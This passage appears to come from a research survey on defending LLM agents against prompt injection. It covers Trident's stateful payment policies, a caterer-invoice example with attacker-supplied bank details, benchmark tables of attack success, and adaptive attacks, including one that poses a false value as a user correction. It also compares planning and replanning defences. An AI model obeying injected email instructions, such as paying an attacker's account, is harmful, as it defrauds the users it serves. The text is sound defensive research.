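Trident's policies are *stateful*, meaning they track earlier calls, so they can limit repeated payments as well as single ones. Each policy is a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. A rule names a tool and conditions on its arguments, and can save values for later rules to check.

In the paper's main example, a manager named Jane forwards a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to follow the email's instructions and pay the invoice. The administrator's policy sets the outer limits for all tasks. The policy model writes a narrower policy within those limits before any model reads the email. At first, the agent may only read Jane's email and reply to its sender. A template adds permission for a single payment of at most $5,000, but only to an account in the company's vendor records.

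Once the agent has looked up the caterer in the vendor file, the monitor fills in the account number and activates the template. If the email gives "new" bank details, a payment to that account fails because the number came from the email. The attacker can still choose among the vendors on file and influence the amount up to the cap. A successful payment uses up the permission, and a second one needs the user's approval.

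For the toner task, a policy could allow one purchase in total, from either supplier, for at most $200. That would block a second $180 order, which COBRA would let through. The rules can test saved values only for equality or membership in a list, so they don't keep a running total. To limit total spending, a policy has to combine a cap on each payment with a limit on the number of payments.

### Trident's results

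ReplanInject has 45 tasks. In 43 of them, untrusted content decides part of the plan. The results below are averages over three repetitions, with every approval request granted automatically.

| Model | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Trident | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 54.2% | 68.1% | 4.1% |
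| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 64.4% | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.3% | 55.2% | 62.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 74.2% | 26.0% | 3.9% |

The researchers chose older models because newer ones resist many of the attacks on their own. Trident completed every run of the two tasks in which the user had named every action. In the 18 tasks where the actions depended on the content, it completed only 22% to 41% of runs under attack. Most successful attacks came from tasks of this kind, where an attacker's request looks like another item on the user's list.

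Unlike Kaer's failures, few of Trident's happened because the planner lacked information. Of 48 failed runs the researchers read, only one failed because the planner needed sealed text. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool.

Trident triggered about one approval request per attacked run on ReplanInject and about one every two attacked runs on AgentDojo. With at most one approval per run, it still completed 48% to 59% of attacked ReplanInject runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more runs (75.2%) than Trident, but it triggered approval requests more often.

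In the best case, where the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack on ReplanInject succeeded. But in the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 43% of unsafe actions even when the request listed the exact arguments. At that rate, roughly 2% of attacks on Trident would succeed. With automatic approval, attacks designed specifically against Trident raised its worst result to 10%. The most successful one presented a false value as a correction to something the user had asked for.

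The researchers set the budgets too high to affect these results. They estimated the effect of smaller budgets by replaying the recorded runs and counting any run that exceeded a budget as a failure. In these replays, capping each budget at 32 bits reduced successful attacks with GPT-4.1 from 4.1% to 3.1% and completed tasks from 54.2% to 49.0%. With the other models, successful attacks fell to between 0.5% and 1.8%, and completed tasks fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. A planner told that its budget was small might use fewer questions, so real runs could turn out differently.

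Two 32-bit budgets still allow 2^64 traces, far too many for anyone to examine. Most of the protection in these tests came from sealed text, policies and the user's decisions.

### How far ahead to commit

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a plan a model should fix before it acts. In one of its two text-based games, the agent has to collect a coin from a known room but isn't told how the nine rooms connect. A *conservative* agent plans only as far as it has observed. An *aggressive* agent guesses the missing connections, plans the whole route, and replans if a move fails. Some aggressive agents also receive accurate statistics about the layouts, such as that one room lies east of another 86% of the time.

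Nearly every run found the coin. The table shows averages per problem across three models that wrote their plans directly.

| Strategy | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Aggressive at first, conservative after some failures, with statistics | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning where an agent has reliable background knowledge and mistakes are easy to undo, and conservative planning where it lacks knowledge or mistakes would be serious. An agent following this advice could rely on guesses to navigate a familiar website but should check before making a payment.

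The games had no attacker, which would make the conservative strategy less attractive. On average, the conservative agent called the model again 3.4 times after its first plan, compared with 1.5 times for the aggressive agent with statistics. On a hostile website, each of those calls would be another chance for false information to affect the plan. In Trident, the extra observations would also use more of the budget.

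Long plans can also fail because models mistake probable facts for certain ones. In a variant of the experiment, the models wrote a formal description of the rooms for a conventional planning program, and they often entered the statistics as if they were facts. A route that depends on three independent connections, each 86% likely, works only about 64% of the time. A planner that treats "Supplier A usually has toner" as a certainty could similarly leave out the branch for when it doesn't.

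*ActGuard* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent, with each action, also lists the tools that would be plausible next. The system then compares the agent's next choice with that list. A tool outside the list isn't automatically blocked, so the agent can still adapt. But the agent writes each list after reading earlier results, so hostile text in those results could influence the list as well.

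### Committed branches and replanning compared

| | Committed branches | Restricted replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen failure | The planner has already written the fallback | The planner has to choose a repair after the failure |
| Unforeseen failure | The plan stops or takes an unsuitable branch | The agent may recover if the planner learns enough |
| Review before the run | All the planned steps | The first plan and the permissions |
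| Cost | Every plan includes every branch | The agent pays for a revision only when it needs one |

Replanning may add little when failures are foreseen. When an agent or tool failed in a fairly ordinary way, Kaer completed 92% of tasks with Sol, mostly by running the step again. A planner could write such a retry in advance and limit what the retry may do, so the agent wouldn't need to call the planner again.

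The advantage of replanning is clearer for unforeseen failures, but it shrinks as the planner gets less information from the system. On tasks whose steps or requirements emerged only during the run, Kaer completed 44% with Sol, compared with 80% for the undefended Magentic-One. On ReplanInject, Trident completed more than half of its runs, while CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed fewer than one in ten.

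A reviewer can check every step of a committed plan before it runs, if the plan is short enough to read carefully. With replanning, the reviewer sees a short first plan but not the later repairs, so the permissions have to be sound for steps that don't exist yet. Kaer's repairs are at least easy to describe, such as moving one step to another agent. But its checks cover capabilities and the flow of outputs, so a pointless or harmful step would pass them if it stayed within the policy.

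Which approach costs less depends on the task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, CaMeL cost $0.034 per run and about $0.08 per completed task, compared with $0.119 and $0.18 for Trident. On ReplanInject, CaMeL completed so few tasks that each one cost about $0.66, compared with less than $0.45 for Trident.

A similar calculation applies to a single branch. If including it adds $0.01 to every plan and a revision costs $0.05 (both invented figures), the branch is cheaper when more than one run in five needs it. By that measure, most browser plans should include a check for cookie notices but not a fallback for a rare checkout failure. An attacker who can make the checkout fail can force a revision as easily as trigger a branch, so for such a failure, what the agent is allowed to do afterwards matters more than the cost.
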